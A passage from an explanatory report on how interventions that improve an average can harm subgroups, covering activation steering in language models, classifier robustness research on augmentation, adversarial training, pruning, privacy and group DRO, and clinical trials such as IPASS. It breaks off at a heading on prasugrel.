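When the differences point in conflicting directions, they partly cancel, so their average, the steering vector, is short. In Braun's thesis, a typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. If all the differences in a dataset were equally long, their average cosine with the steering vector would be about 0.5 in the most steerable datasets and below 0.25 in the least steerable.

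A related predictor is how well the vector separates the two kinds of answer. Braun and colleagues placed each answer's activations on a line in the vector's direction. The wanted and unwanted answers formed two distinct groups on this line in the most steerable datasets but overlapped in the least steerable ones.

Braun concludes that adding one fixed vector is too simple a change for some behaviours. Changing the training data didn't help much. All seven kinds of training prompt produced a positive average effect, but each left 29% to 43% of inputs anti-steerable, meaning that steering pushed them the wrong way. For most datasets, the vector hardly changed direction once it was based on about 150 questions, so adding more questions of the same kind would probably do little.

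This explains why some behaviours are harder to steer than others. But the correlations are calculated across whole datasets, so they don't show that the anti-steerable inputs are the ones whose own activation differences point away from the steering vector.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the comparison to six newer models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 38 datasets on persona, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

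SNR = |v|² / (variance among wanted answers + variance among unwanted answers)

The variances are summed over all activation dimensions. The ratio's correlation with steerability ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 across the six models. It was still 0.74 after controlling for differences between datasets, and also after controlling for differences between layers. The agreement measure from Braun and colleagues did almost as well, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.82.

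To find out why the ratio works, Bhattarai and Alhanai made artificial activations in which they knew the true direction of the behaviour. The ratio closely tracked how well the vector recovered that direction (a rank correlation of 0.91) and was only weakly related to how many other features were active. This supports the idea that steering fails when the average differs from the behaviour's true direction, at least if such a direction exists. The artificial data was built to have one, but a real behaviour may have several or none.

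Part of the correlation in real models may also come from how the ratio is defined. Its numerator is the squared length of the steering vector, and a longer vector gives a bigger push at the same multiplier. Bhattarai and Alhanai acknowledge that their results don't establish that better separation causes better steering. They measure the slope of a dataset's average, so developers can't use that measure to identify which inputs will move the wrong way.

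### Directions in which small changes have large effects

*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to a small part of the steering vector. The paper measures how sharply the model's first output token responds to changes in the vector v, using the loss L(v) = −log p(target token), averaged over 12 prompts. The Hessian, a table of the loss's second derivatives, describes how the loss curves in each direction. In the directions of highest curvature, which the paper calls sharp, a small change in the vector can have a large effect.

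Azizi and colleagues argue that the effect in these directions varies erratically between inputs because it depends on how later layers process each one. Typically, only 1% to 5% of a CAA vector's squared length lay in the 15 sharpest directions. They tested this component alone in 36 combinations of three models (7 to 8 billion weights), four behaviours and three layers. They report that it reversed the intended behaviour in all 36, with anti-steering rates of 53% to 100%.

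The paper's definition of anti-steering makes that result less decisive. It counts an input as anti-steered if an unwanted first token is more probable than the wanted one after steering. An input can therefore count even if steering improved it, because the unsteered model may have favoured the unwanted token by more. Random directions also produced anti-steering rates of 60% to 86% in most combinations. The sharp component reached at least 95% in 12 of the 36 combinations, which is hard to attribute to the measure alone, but little can be inferred about curvature from rates near 70%.

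The effect of removing the sharp component is better evidence. Azizi and colleagues subtracted it from the vector and had the models write longer responses. The corrected vector beat the original in all 25 comparisons. The largest gains came from vectors meant to make models refuse harmful requests:

| Model | Refusals without steering | With the original vector | With the sharp part removed |
|---|---|---|---|
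| Qwen2.5-7B | 78% | 36–44% | 88–98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | 24–52% | 74–76% |

The ranges cover different layers. The original vectors made these models less safe on average, so an ordinary before-and-after test would have caught the harm. Reversing the vector wasn't enough. At one layer of Qwen, the reversed vector produced 68% refusals, while the corrected one produced 98%.

However, the original vectors may have been unusually poor, because Azizi and colleagues built each from only 20 pairs of examples. Braun found that a stable direction required about 150 pairs in most datasets. Some of the benefit could come from removing noise that a larger sample would have averaged out.

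Even the corrected vector also made Qwen refuse more harmless requests. At a lower strength, the original refusal vector raised Qwen's refusal rate on 100 harmless XSTest prompts from 4% to 16%, and the corrected vector raised it to 11%.

Curvature doesn't yet explain which inputs steering pushes the wrong way. The Hessian is averaged over prompts, so it can't show how the response varies between them. When Azizi and colleagues steered only along the flattest directions, anti-steering fell to zero for one model and behaviour, but in half of the 12 model-behaviour pairs, anti-steering was still 50% or more even at the best layer.

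### Predicting success for a single prompt

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) examines failures on individual prompts, counting steering as a failure when the target isn't the model's most probable next token. In the most common type of failure, the prompt's own activations pointed away from the steering direction. This type made up 30% to 90% of failures, depending on the model family and behaviour. The paper interprets it as the model not representing the concept for that prompt. Evaluators could use the direction of the activations to define a subgroup, because they can calculate it before the model answers. However, steering may have pushed the model the right way on some of these prompts, but not far enough to count as a success. Another 10% to 35% of failures looked the same as successes on every feature measured.

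Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, built a predictor for free-text responses. They steered three small models toward 150 concepts, such as using emojis or giving an explicit warning, on 50 prompts at many strengths. A language model labelled each of the 1.4 million responses as under-steered (the concept was missing), successful, or over-steered (the response no longer addressed the prompt coherently).

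The predictor generates up to six tokens with steering, then runs the same text through the unsteered model and compares the activations. A set of decision trees uses the differences to predict the label. Fan and colleagues scored the predictor by macro-F1, which gives the three labels equal weight and has a maximum of 1. For vectors built from average differences, as in CAA, the score was about 0.8 on concepts seen in training and 0.72 on new ones.

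The predictor detected over-steering best, catching 87% to 93% of cases, but it misclassified 20% to 37% of successes as under-steering. Based on the trees' importance scores, more than three quarters of the predictive information came from the first two tokens.

This is early enough to stop a bad response or change the steering strength, as methods that adapt steering to each input do. It doesn't strictly identify a subgroup of inputs, because the steered model must begin its answer first. The three labels also have no category for reversal, so a response with less of the wanted behaviour than before would count as under-steered, as would one that steering hadn't changed. The study therefore shows that steering failures are partly predictable, but it doesn't show that harm can be predicted.

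### Side effects on other behaviours

A steering vector can work as intended on its target behaviour and still make the model worse in other ways. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured these side effects for 67 behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used 96 prompts from six contexts, including coding, emotional support and borderline-harmful requests. For each vector they generated 20 responses per prompt, at five strengths, and a judge model scored every response from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. Each entry in their matrix of side effects is the slope of one behaviour's score against the strength of one vector, averaged over the prompts.

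Depending on the model, 33% to 50% of the pairs tested showed a statistically significant side effect, which is about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. Over the range of strengths that left the text intact, the median side effect changed the score by 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for random vectors. Many of the side effects followed a single pattern, making responses either more elaborate or more terse. Not all of these changes are harmful, since a longer explanation may be welcome.

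Side effects also depended on which behavior was steered. On Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviors where each significantly affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases.

This rules out the common shortcut of assuming that similar vectors have similar effects. The cosine between two vectors is the same in either order, so it can't predict effects with opposite signs. The best similarity measure explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. A vector's similarity to the refusal direction also didn't predict its effect on refusals, so a developer can't assume that a vector is safe because it points away from refusal.

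Ong and colleagues made better predictions by using ordinary, unsteered text to learn how a change at one layer affects a later one. For the largest tenth of predicted side effects, they correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. These predictions could help a developer choose what to test, but they are wrong too often to replace testing.

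Each entry in the matrix pools all six contexts, so an entry near zero could combine an increase on coding prompts with a decrease in emotional conversations.

One proposed cause of side effects is that different behaviours share the same directions in a model's activations. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) argues that this overlap makes it hard to change one behaviour without changing others. Fine-tuning may increase the overlap. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (2025), steering meant to reduce social bias suppressed stereotypical outputs in pretrained models but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned ones. Aggregate scores concealed this difference. The paper's explanation is that fine-tuning entangles unrelated behaviours, but this is a hypothesis.

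Steering against bias can also turn correct answers into wrong ones. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that steering corrected 7% to 20% of the errors caused by misleading cues in prompts, while preserving at least 90% of correct answers. The net effect depends on how many answers were correct before steering. If a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right and makes 200 errors because of such cues, steering would fix 14 to 40 of the errors but could make up to 80 correct answers wrong.

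Steering refusals can involve a similar trade-off. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé) found that steering against over-refusal can make a model less robust even when the model passes standard safety checks.

### From answer letters to free text

The finding that about a third of inputs are anti-steerable comes from multiple-choice questions, as do the results on agreement and separability. Tan and colleagues justify this format by citing earlier work in which multiple-choice results correlated with open-ended ones. When a model starts its response with an option's letter, the rest of the response usually fits that option. Steering is therefore probably unreliable in free text too, but a correlation between overall results doesn't mean that the same share of inputs moves the wrong way.

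Logits can make steering look better than it is. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) found that about a quarter of prompts resisted steering at ordinary strengths. A multiplier of 8 moved the logit difference on almost all of them, but the responses often became incoherent or went off topic. (The paper calls the resistant prompts "anti-steerable", though they barely moved rather than moving the wrong way.)

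A first-token measure can also miss changes that build up over a long response. Azizi and colleagues found that removing the sharp component hardly changed the first token's probabilities but greatly changed the full responses. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) found differences in models' free-text responses, including promotional content and occasional hate speech, that single-token scores didn't detect.

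Studies confirm that steering often fails when models write free text. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, only 11% to 23% of steered responses were successful, though many of the responses were produced with steering that was too weak or too strong. Ong and colleagues could reliably steer 47 to 52 of their 67 behaviours. The others either didn't respond clearly or moved significantly the wrong way in at least one context.

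Neither result gives the share of prompts that steering makes worse. Ong and colleagues calculate a slope for every prompt before averaging, so an evaluator could use their method to count the prompts with a negative slope for the behaviour being steered. The evaluator would have to compare that count with the count for a random vector, because the responses are sampled and about half the slopes would be negative by chance even if the vector did nothing.

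## What does research on machine-learning robustness show?

Before chat models became common, researchers had found uneven effects in classifiers, which are models that sort each input into one of a fixed set of classes. Most of this work dates from 2019 to 2022 and uses images. The experiments were often better controlled than those on language models, because researchers could train the same network many times with and without a technique.

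### Image cropping and the classes it harms

Data augmentation means training a model on altered copies of its training examples. One common form, random cropping, shows the network only part of each photo, and the developer sets the smallest share of the photo that a crop may keep. In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2022), Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun varied this minimum from 100% (no cropping) to 8% (the usual setting). They trained 20 networks at each setting on ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 classes.

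Cropping training images more heavily raised average accuracy but lowered it for some classes, from 68% to 46% on "barn spider" and from 62% to 40% on "academic gown". The harm persisted when researchers reused the networks to identify plants and animals in another dataset. Accuracy on one class there fell from 70% to 30%, even though the heavier cropping was applied only in the original training.

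Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, measured the trade-off for groups of classes:

| Classes | Accuracy with mild cropping (60% minimum) | Accuracy with strong cropping (8% minimum) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 most harmed | 59.11% | 53.93% | −5.18 points |
| Other 950 | 75.47% | 77.99% | +2.52 |
| All 1,000 | 74.65% | 76.79% | +2.14 |

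This is a qualitative interaction. Because the harmed classes make up only 5% of the total, their losses lower the average by about a quarter of a point. Kirichenko and colleagues picked these 50 classes because they had lost the most, so chance may have inflated the measured loss.

Much of the measured harm also came from ImageNet's labels. Each photo has only one, although many photos show several objects or fit more than one label. When Kirichenko and colleagues accepted any plausible label, the accuracy loss in the 50 classes shrank from about 5 points to 1. The strongest cropping then gave the best accuracy of any setting on "barn spider". However, 37 classes still lost more than 4 points, though none lost more than 11.

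Chance variation between training runs can also exaggerate the number of harmed classes. *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021) compared each of five networks trained with random cropping with each of five trained without it. Across these 25 pairings, cropping lowered accuracy on an average of 12.3% of classes, but only 17 of the 1,000 classes did worse in more than 70% of the pairings. The largest drop was 22 points, for "cassette player".

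### Why the obvious fix failed

Balestriero and colleagues suggested that cropping removes the information that identifies some objects. Networks could recognise some classes from 8% of the photo, while for others the information began to disappear once a crop kept less than about half. However, when the researchers stopped cropping photos from the classes that cropping had harmed, accuracy on those classes fell just as before.

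Kirichenko and colleagues explained the failure by looking at which wrong answers the networks gave. A small crop from a photo of a car may show only a wheel, but its label is still "car". A network trained on many such crops answers "car" when given a photo of a wheel. The harm to "wheel" therefore comes from cropping the car photos, and leaving the wheel photos uncropped doesn't prevent it.

They then reduced cropping for the 50 classes that networks had begun to wrongly predict more often, such as "car". Accuracy on the harmed classes rose from 53.93% to 56.34%, recovering nearly half of the loss, while average accuracy fell by only 0.11 points. In the same comparison, the earlier remedy lowered accuracy on the harmed classes to 43.02%.

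Most of the confusions were between similar things, such as a frying pan and a wok. About 10% were between unrelated things, such as a bath towel and a pillow, and better labels can't explain those.

The developer of a deployed classifier doesn't know a photo's class in advance, so they couldn't send only the barn spider photos to a network trained with milder cropping.

### Adversarial training

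An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly to make a model fail. Adversarial training defends against such inputs by including them in the training data. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested this defense on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes of equal size. The table shows error rates for the two hardest and two easiest classes.

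| Class | Ordinary photos: before | After | Attacked photos: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 100% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 100% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 100% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 100% | 34.3% |
| Average of all ten | about 7% | 15.5% | 100% | 56.4% |

All four classes got worse on ordinary photos and better on attacked ones. As with detoxification and dialect, only the size of each effect differed between the classes. Cats had the largest loss and the smallest gain.

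When errors on altered and unaltered photos are combined, adversarial training can help some classes and harm others. Suppose attackers alter 30% of photos and every error is equally bad. By the figures in the table, adversarial training would lower the error rate by about 7 percentage points on average and 17 for cars, but raise it by 11 for cats. It would lower the error rate for cats only if attackers altered more than about 58% of photos, compared with about 6% for cars.

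Xu, Liu and colleagues also prove, for a simple case, that adversarial training can raise one class's error rate on unaltered inputs while lowering another's. Their case has two equally common classes of points, centred at −θ and +θ, with the points around +θ more spread out. Even without adversarial training, the straight boundary that minimises total errors gives the spread-out class a higher error rate. If an attacker can move each coordinate by up to ε, training against the attack is equivalent to training on classes whose centres are ε closer to zero in every coordinate. These shifted classes overlap more, so the best boundary moves toward the spread-out class. On unaltered points, the spread-out class's error rate therefore rises and the compact class's falls.

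Later researchers accept that the class gaps are real and focus on reducing them. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) attributes the gaps to some classes being closer in meaning than others. Cats, for example, are close to dogs, birds and deer, while cars are close to fewer classes. *GF-Score* (2026) lists remedies proposed since 2021, such as adjusting the strength of the attack for each class, but criticizes them because they all change the training and don't help anyone audit a finished model.

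### Pruning

Pruning sets many of a network's weights to zero so that it takes less compute to run. For *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues trained 30 ImageNet networks at each level of pruning.

| Weights removed | Average accuracy | Classes significantly affected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – |
| 30% | 76.46% | 68 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 |
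| 70% | 75.02% | 372 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 |

A class counted as affected if its accuracy changed significantly more or less than the average, so the counts include some classes that gained, though the losses were larger on average. With 1,000 classes and a 5% significance threshold, about 50 would qualify by chance. The 68 classes in the 30% row are therefore weak evidence, but the counts at 50% pruning and above are far too high to be due to chance.

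For each image, Hooker and colleagues also compared the most common answer from the 30 pruned networks with the most common answer from the 30 unpruned ones. At 90% pruning, the two answers differed on about 10% of ImageNet test images. Using the most common answer removes much of the noise in an ordinary count of negative flips, but the 10% also includes images on which pruning improved the answer.

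In a sample of the images, human reviewers judged that 20% of the affected ones had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others. The affected images also more often showed several objects (59% vs. 40%) or required a fine distinction between similar classes (44% vs. 9%). As with cropping, problems with the labels may explain some of the apparent damage.

*Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar, 2026) reports a speech recognition result that is closer to the pattern in the worked example. The researchers studied a system in which one network processes the audio and a language model writes the transcript. They removed the top two of the audio network's 32 layers and retrained the part that connects it to the language model. The word error rate fell from 21.6% to 21.1% overall but rose from 27.2% to 28.1% for Black speakers, who already had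 the highest error rate and were the only group whose rate rose significantly.

The rise is less certain than its p-value of 0.009 suggests. Kolluri and colleagues trained one system at each setting and calculated the p-value by resampling the recordings, so it doesn't account for variation between training runs. After a Bonferroni correction for the seven ethnic groups tested, the p-value is about 0.06.

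The average hid the harm only in the largest of three systems. In the other two, removing two layers raised the overall error rate by 2.3 and 10.8 percentage points, so a developer would have seen the damage. When Kolluri and colleagues removed eight layers from the largest system, the error rate reached 51.0% for Black speakers and 26.5% for Asian speakers, but the overall rate also rose to 37.6%. On a second set of recordings, differences between accents persisted but didn't clearly widen.

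Quantization, which stores each weight less precisely, seems to cause less uneven damage. In Hooker and colleagues' experiments, the three forms of quantization significantly affected 58 to 144 classes. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025) found in *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* that quantization could reduce toxicity but tended to slightly increase stereotypes and unfairness in generated text. These trends were broadly the same across demographic subgroups, so the trade-off was mainly between kinds of harm.

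### Training with privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can influence a model, which makes it harder to extract private data. The usual method changes each training step. The software first computes a gradient for each example, which is the adjustment to the weights that would reduce the error on it. It then shortens any gradient g that is longer than a limit S,

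g → g · min(1, S/|g|),

and adds random noise to the total.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, tested differentially private training on handwritten digits after cutting the number of training images of "8" from 5,851 to 500. Ordinary training reached 97% accuracy on "8" and 99% on "2", which was still common. Private training reached 77% on "8" and 98% on "2". Shortening the gradients without adding noise gave 93% on "8", as did adding noise without shortening the gradients, so most of the lost accuracy came from combining the two steps.

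A network sees few examples of a rare class, so it keeps making large errors on them, and large errors produce long gradients. After 60 passes through the data, a typical gradient for "8" was still about 110 units long, compared with 11 for common digits. Shortening both to length 1 removes 99% of the adjustment for "8" and 91% for the others. The noise then overwhelms much of what remains for "8", because each step includes only two or three examples of it.

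Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained language models, with and without differential privacy, to predict the next word in posts by 80,000 Reddit users. Overall accuracy was about 18% for both models, but the private model was less accurate for users with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words and much more accurate for users with extremely small vocabularies. The improvement was partly artificial, because the researchers had replaced emojis and rare words with a single placeholder, which is easy to predict.

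They also classified the sentiment of tweets, using 60,000 in Standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. Private training reduced accuracy much more for the tweets in African-American English. But to make the task easier, they had added to most tweets an emoji that indicated both the dialect and the right answer, so the size of the drop is weak evidence of how private training would affect accuracy on ordinary text.

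Later researchers disputed whether private training has to have unequal effects. In *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) describe a 2023 study that attributed the inequality to developers reusing settings, such as the learning rate, that they had chosen for ordinary training. When Demelius and colleagues ran their own tests, choosing settings specifically for private training often gave a better balance of accuracy and fairness but did not reliably remove the unequal effect. The result also varied with the dataset and the measure. When predicting income, private training widened the gap between men and women in accuracy but not in another common measure of performance.

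Theoretical work supports the original explanation and adds to it. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) derives bounds on each group's error and traces the differences between groups to three sources: gradient clipping, the amount of data from each group, and the strength of each group's distinguishing features. Giving every group the same amount of data would address only the second.

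### When the subgroup has no label

All these researchers could look for harm by class, speaker or dialect because their data included those labels. When a class contains unlabelled subgroups, a model can do badly on one of them without anyone noticing, a problem called hidden stratification.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that detected collapsed lungs in chest X-rays with a score of 0.87. The score is the chance that the model ranks a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it. A radiologist who reviewed the model's errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. After the radiologist labelled the drains, the score was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without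 one.

The model's overall score looked good because 80% of the patients with collapsed lungs in the test set were already being treated with chest drains. It did worst on the patients without drains, who most needed a diagnosis because an untreated collapsed lung can kill.

The study didn't test an intervention, but harm from one could be missed in the same way. If an update improved detection in cases with drains and worsened it in cases without them, the overall score could rise, and a breakdown by age or sex might show nothing unusual.

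Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also describe a more systematic approach in which experts list the important kinds of case in advance and label all of them in the test set. This is expensive and finds only problems that the experts thought of. Missing labels are still an obstacle. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the labels that developers of medical imaging systems can most easily get don't always match the failures that matter to patients.

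### Training for the worst group

If the groups do have labels, developers can report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in whichever group has the lowest. They can also train for it. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a measure of error, over all examples. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead looks for the model θ whose highest group loss is as low as possible:

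min over θ of max over g of E[loss(θ; x, y) | group = g]

Here x is an input, y is its correct label and g is a group.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) tests the method on Waterbirds, a dataset they made by placing photos of birds on new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, so a network can do well on average by using the background to classify the birds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

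| Training method | Penalty on large weights | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Standard | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Group DRO | Standard | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Ordinary | Strong | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Group DRO | Strong | 96.6% | 84.6% |

With the standard penalty, group DRO helped on Waterbirds but made almost no difference on two other datasets. The networks were large enough to memorise every training example, including the rare ones. Group DRO works by reducing the highest group loss, so it has almost no effect once the loss is near zero in every group. A network can still fail to recognise new waterbirds on land after memorising the 56 in the training set.

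Regularisation limits how closely a network can fit its training data. Sagawa and colleagues penalised large weights with the term λ|θ|² and raised λ from 0.0001 to 1. The network could no longer fit every image, so the training method determined which ones it got right. Ordinary training misclassified most of the rare group, with only 35.7% accuracy in the worst group even on the training images, while group DRO still reached 97.5%. Stopping training early had a similar effect.

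The strong penalty can itself help on average and harm a group. In a test of identifying hair colour in a dataset of celebrity faces, adding it to ordinary training raised average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.8% but lowered accuracy on the worst-performing group from 41.1% to 37.8%.

Worst-group accuracy can also miss harm, because it measures the worst group's performance and not the change in each group. In the worked example in the first section, the unsafe rate fell from 20% to 10% on ordinary prompts. If the rate on dialect prompts had risen from 10% to only 15%, the worst group's rate would have improved from 20% to 15%, even though the intervention had made responses to dialect prompts less safe. An evaluator therefore needs to measure the change within every group. A narrower gap between groups doesn't rule out harm either, since it can result from making the better-off groups worse,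 which is called levelling down.

Later results are mixed. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports that on Waterbirds, group DRO reached 91.4% accuracy in the worst group and 93.5% on average. The gap was much wider on CivilComments, a dataset for detecting toxic online comments, with 70.0% in the worst group and 89.9% on average.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that group DRO needs a group label for every training and validation example and can still produce a classifier about as biased as one from ordinary training. Protection for a rare group may also fail when the makeup of that group changes. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), most existing methods had notably lower worst-group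 accuracy on Waterbirds after the researchers changed the mix of species within the rare group.

### Searching for subgroups among the errors

Slice discovery methods search for subgroups on which a model performs poorly, without using subgroup labels. They represent each input as an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar inputs close together, and look for clusters with many errors. A person then examines each cluster, or slice, to see what its members have in common.

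Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a basic version on X-rays. Among the collapsed-lung cases, 84% of those in a low-error cluster had drains, compared with 17% in a high-error cluster, so the method would have led a reviewer to the problem. On X-rays of bones and joints, it failed to separate the known subgroups. For example, images with metal hardware made up 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other.

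*Domino* (2022) improved on this by taking the model's errors into account when forming the clusters. It also used embeddings that place images and text in the same space, so the software could suggest a description of each slice. The paper left to future work the slices on which the model does only slightly worse, which are also the ones an evaluator is least likely to notice without help.

Researchers usually test these methods by planting slices in a dataset and checking whether the software finds them. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) used a benchmark of 886 settings with planted slices and reports better results than Domino. A common score, which *CB-SLICE* (2026) also uses, counts how many of the ten most typical members of each proposed slice belong to a given planted slice. It then takes the highest count for each planted slice and averages those counts.

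This score doesn't penalise false alarms. A method that proposes 20 slices can score perfectly if one of them matches the only planted slice, even if the other 19 are meaningless. Counting the real slices a method finds is also difficult because, as *GH-ESD* (2025) points out, a proposed slice may cover half of a real one or combine two.

Outside such tests, the correct slices are unknown. *HiBug2* (2025) reports that the field has no standard way to evaluate its methods and that different slices may share a cause. When the researchers fixed one slice, performance also improved on others that overlapped with it. An evaluator should therefore treat a proposed slice as a hypothesis, describe it using features visible in the input, and test it on new data.

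Slice discovery also looks for errors rather than harm from an intervention. A cluster may still have a high error rate even though the intervention lowered it. To look for harm, an evaluator could cluster inputs by how much their scores changed between the versions with and without the intervention. Causal forests, covered in a later section, search for differences in effect more directly.

### Which mechanisms carry over to language models

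Learned shortcuts are the mechanism with the best evidence in language models. The X-ray model seems to have used chest drains as a shortcut, much as the toxicity classifiers described earlier used dialect. The detoxified models wrote free text, so such shortcuts can affect a finished model even if it doesn't choose from a fixed list of classes.

Rare examples should also have little influence in safety training. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov observed their weak influence in next-word prediction, which is also how language models learn from text. Safety training with few examples in some language could have little effect in that language, or an effect determined mostly by the examples in other languages. But the large drop on the digit "8" depended on combining shortened gradients with added noise, which ordinary safety training doesn't do.

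Removing weights or layers by pruning can damage any network. This is a reason to repeat safety tests after compressing a model, but it doesn't explain harm from a safety prompt or a steering vector, since neither removes any part of the network.

The mechanisms behind cropping and adversarial training depend the most on fixed classes. A classifier that labels more images "car" must use other labels less often, whereas a model writing free text doesn't choose from a fixed list. The nearest equivalent is the decision to refuse, which sorts requests into two groups. Training a model to refuse more harmful requests could also make it refuse harmless ones that resemble them, much as training on crops of cars made classifiers worse at recognizing wheels. If so, developers may need to change the harmful training examples that resemble the wrongly refused requests, as well as add more harmless ones.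 The experiments on images make this worth testing, but they don't show that it would work.

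## What do clinical trials show about harm hidden behind a good average?

Medical researchers have looked for subgroups of patients harmed by treatments for decades, and later trials have sometimes checked their findings. In a trial, researchers randomly assign patients to treatments and compare outcomes, first across all patients and then within subgroups.

In the three trials below, the new treatment was better on average but appeared worse for one group of patients. The ratio is the rate of bad outcomes under the new treatment divided by the rate under the alternative, so a ratio below 1 means the new treatment did better. If the confidence interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no effect.

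| Trial and outcome | Patients | Number | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **IPASS:** cancer progression or death | All | 1,217 | 0.74 (0.65–0.85) |
| | EGFR mutation | 261 | 0.48 (0.36–0.64) |
| | No EGFR mutation | 176 | 2.85 (2.05–3.98) |
| **TRITON-TIMI 38:** death, heart attack, stroke or major bleeding | All | 13,608 | 0.87 (0.79–0.95) |
| | No earlier stroke | 13,090 | 0.84 (0.76–0.93) |
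| | Earlier stroke or mini-stroke | 518 | 1.54 (1.02–2.32) |
| **RECOVERY:** death within 28 days | All | 6,425 | 0.83 (0.75–0.93) |
| | On a ventilator | 1,007 | 0.64 (0.51–0.81) |
| | On oxygen only | 3,883 | 0.82 (0.72–0.94) |
| | On neither | 1,535 | 1.19 (0.92–1.55) |

### Gefitinib and the EGFR mutation

The IPASS trial compared chemotherapy with gefitinib, a pill that blocks EGFR, a protein that promotes cell growth. *Gefitinib or Carboplatin–Paclitaxel in Pulmonary Adenocarcinoma* (Mok, Wu and colleagues, 2009) reports the results for East Asian patients with advanced lung cancer who had smoked little or not at all. After a year, 24.9% of patients on gefitinib were alive and their cancer had not progressed, compared with 6.7% of those on chemotherapy.

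This average combined two opposite effects. Compared with chemotherapy, gefitinib roughly halved the rate of progression or death in patients whose tumours had a mutation in the EGFR gene, but nearly tripled it in patients whose tumours didn't. Among patients without the mutation, tumours responded in 1.1% of those given gefitinib (one person) and 23.5% of those given chemotherapy.

The usual subgroup breakdowns would have missed this harm. Gefitinib did better in every clinical subgroup, including those defined by age, sex, smoking history and stage of disease. Only a laboratory test of the tumour separated the patients it helped from those it harmed. Similarly, only a new label for chest drains exposed the weakness of the X-ray model described earlier.

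The average also depended heavily on who took part. About 60% of the tumours tested in IPASS had the mutation, compared with 12% to 15% in two trials that had not selected patients in this way. If the rate in IPASS had been that low, the same two subgroup effects would very probably have made chemotherapy look better on average.

Mok and colleagues had planned the analysis by mutation, though only as an exploratory one, and had usable samples from just 36% of patients. But the biological evidence for separating patients by mutation was strong. In an earlier trial, ISEL, tumours responded to gefitinib in 37.5% of 16 patients with a mutation and 2.6% of 116 without. *Epidermal growth factor receptor (EGFR) mutation and personalized therapy* recounts that ISEL had also suggested longer survival with gefitinib in Asian patients and people who had never smoked, which led to IPASS. Ancestry and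 smoking history turned out to be rough stand-ins for the mutation.

The harm to patients without the mutation is relative to chemotherapy. Gefitinib did almost nothing for them, and taking it first delayed a treatment that might have worked. It is unclear whether they also died sooner than those who started with chemotherapy. The hazard ratio for death was 1.38, but the confidence interval ran from 0.92 to 2.09, and many patients in both groups later switched to the other kind of drug.

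Two later trials enrolled only patients with EGFR mutations. According to *Advances in molecular-based personalized non-small-cell lung cancer therapy*, gefitinib extended the median time without progression from 5.4 to 10.8 months in one and from 6.3 to 9.2 months in the other. These trials confirmed the benefit but couldn't test the harm, because they excluded the patients at risk of it. European regulators approved gefitinib in 2009 only for patients with an activating EGFR mutation, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved it as a first treatment with a similar restriction in 2015.

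### Prasugrel after a stroke

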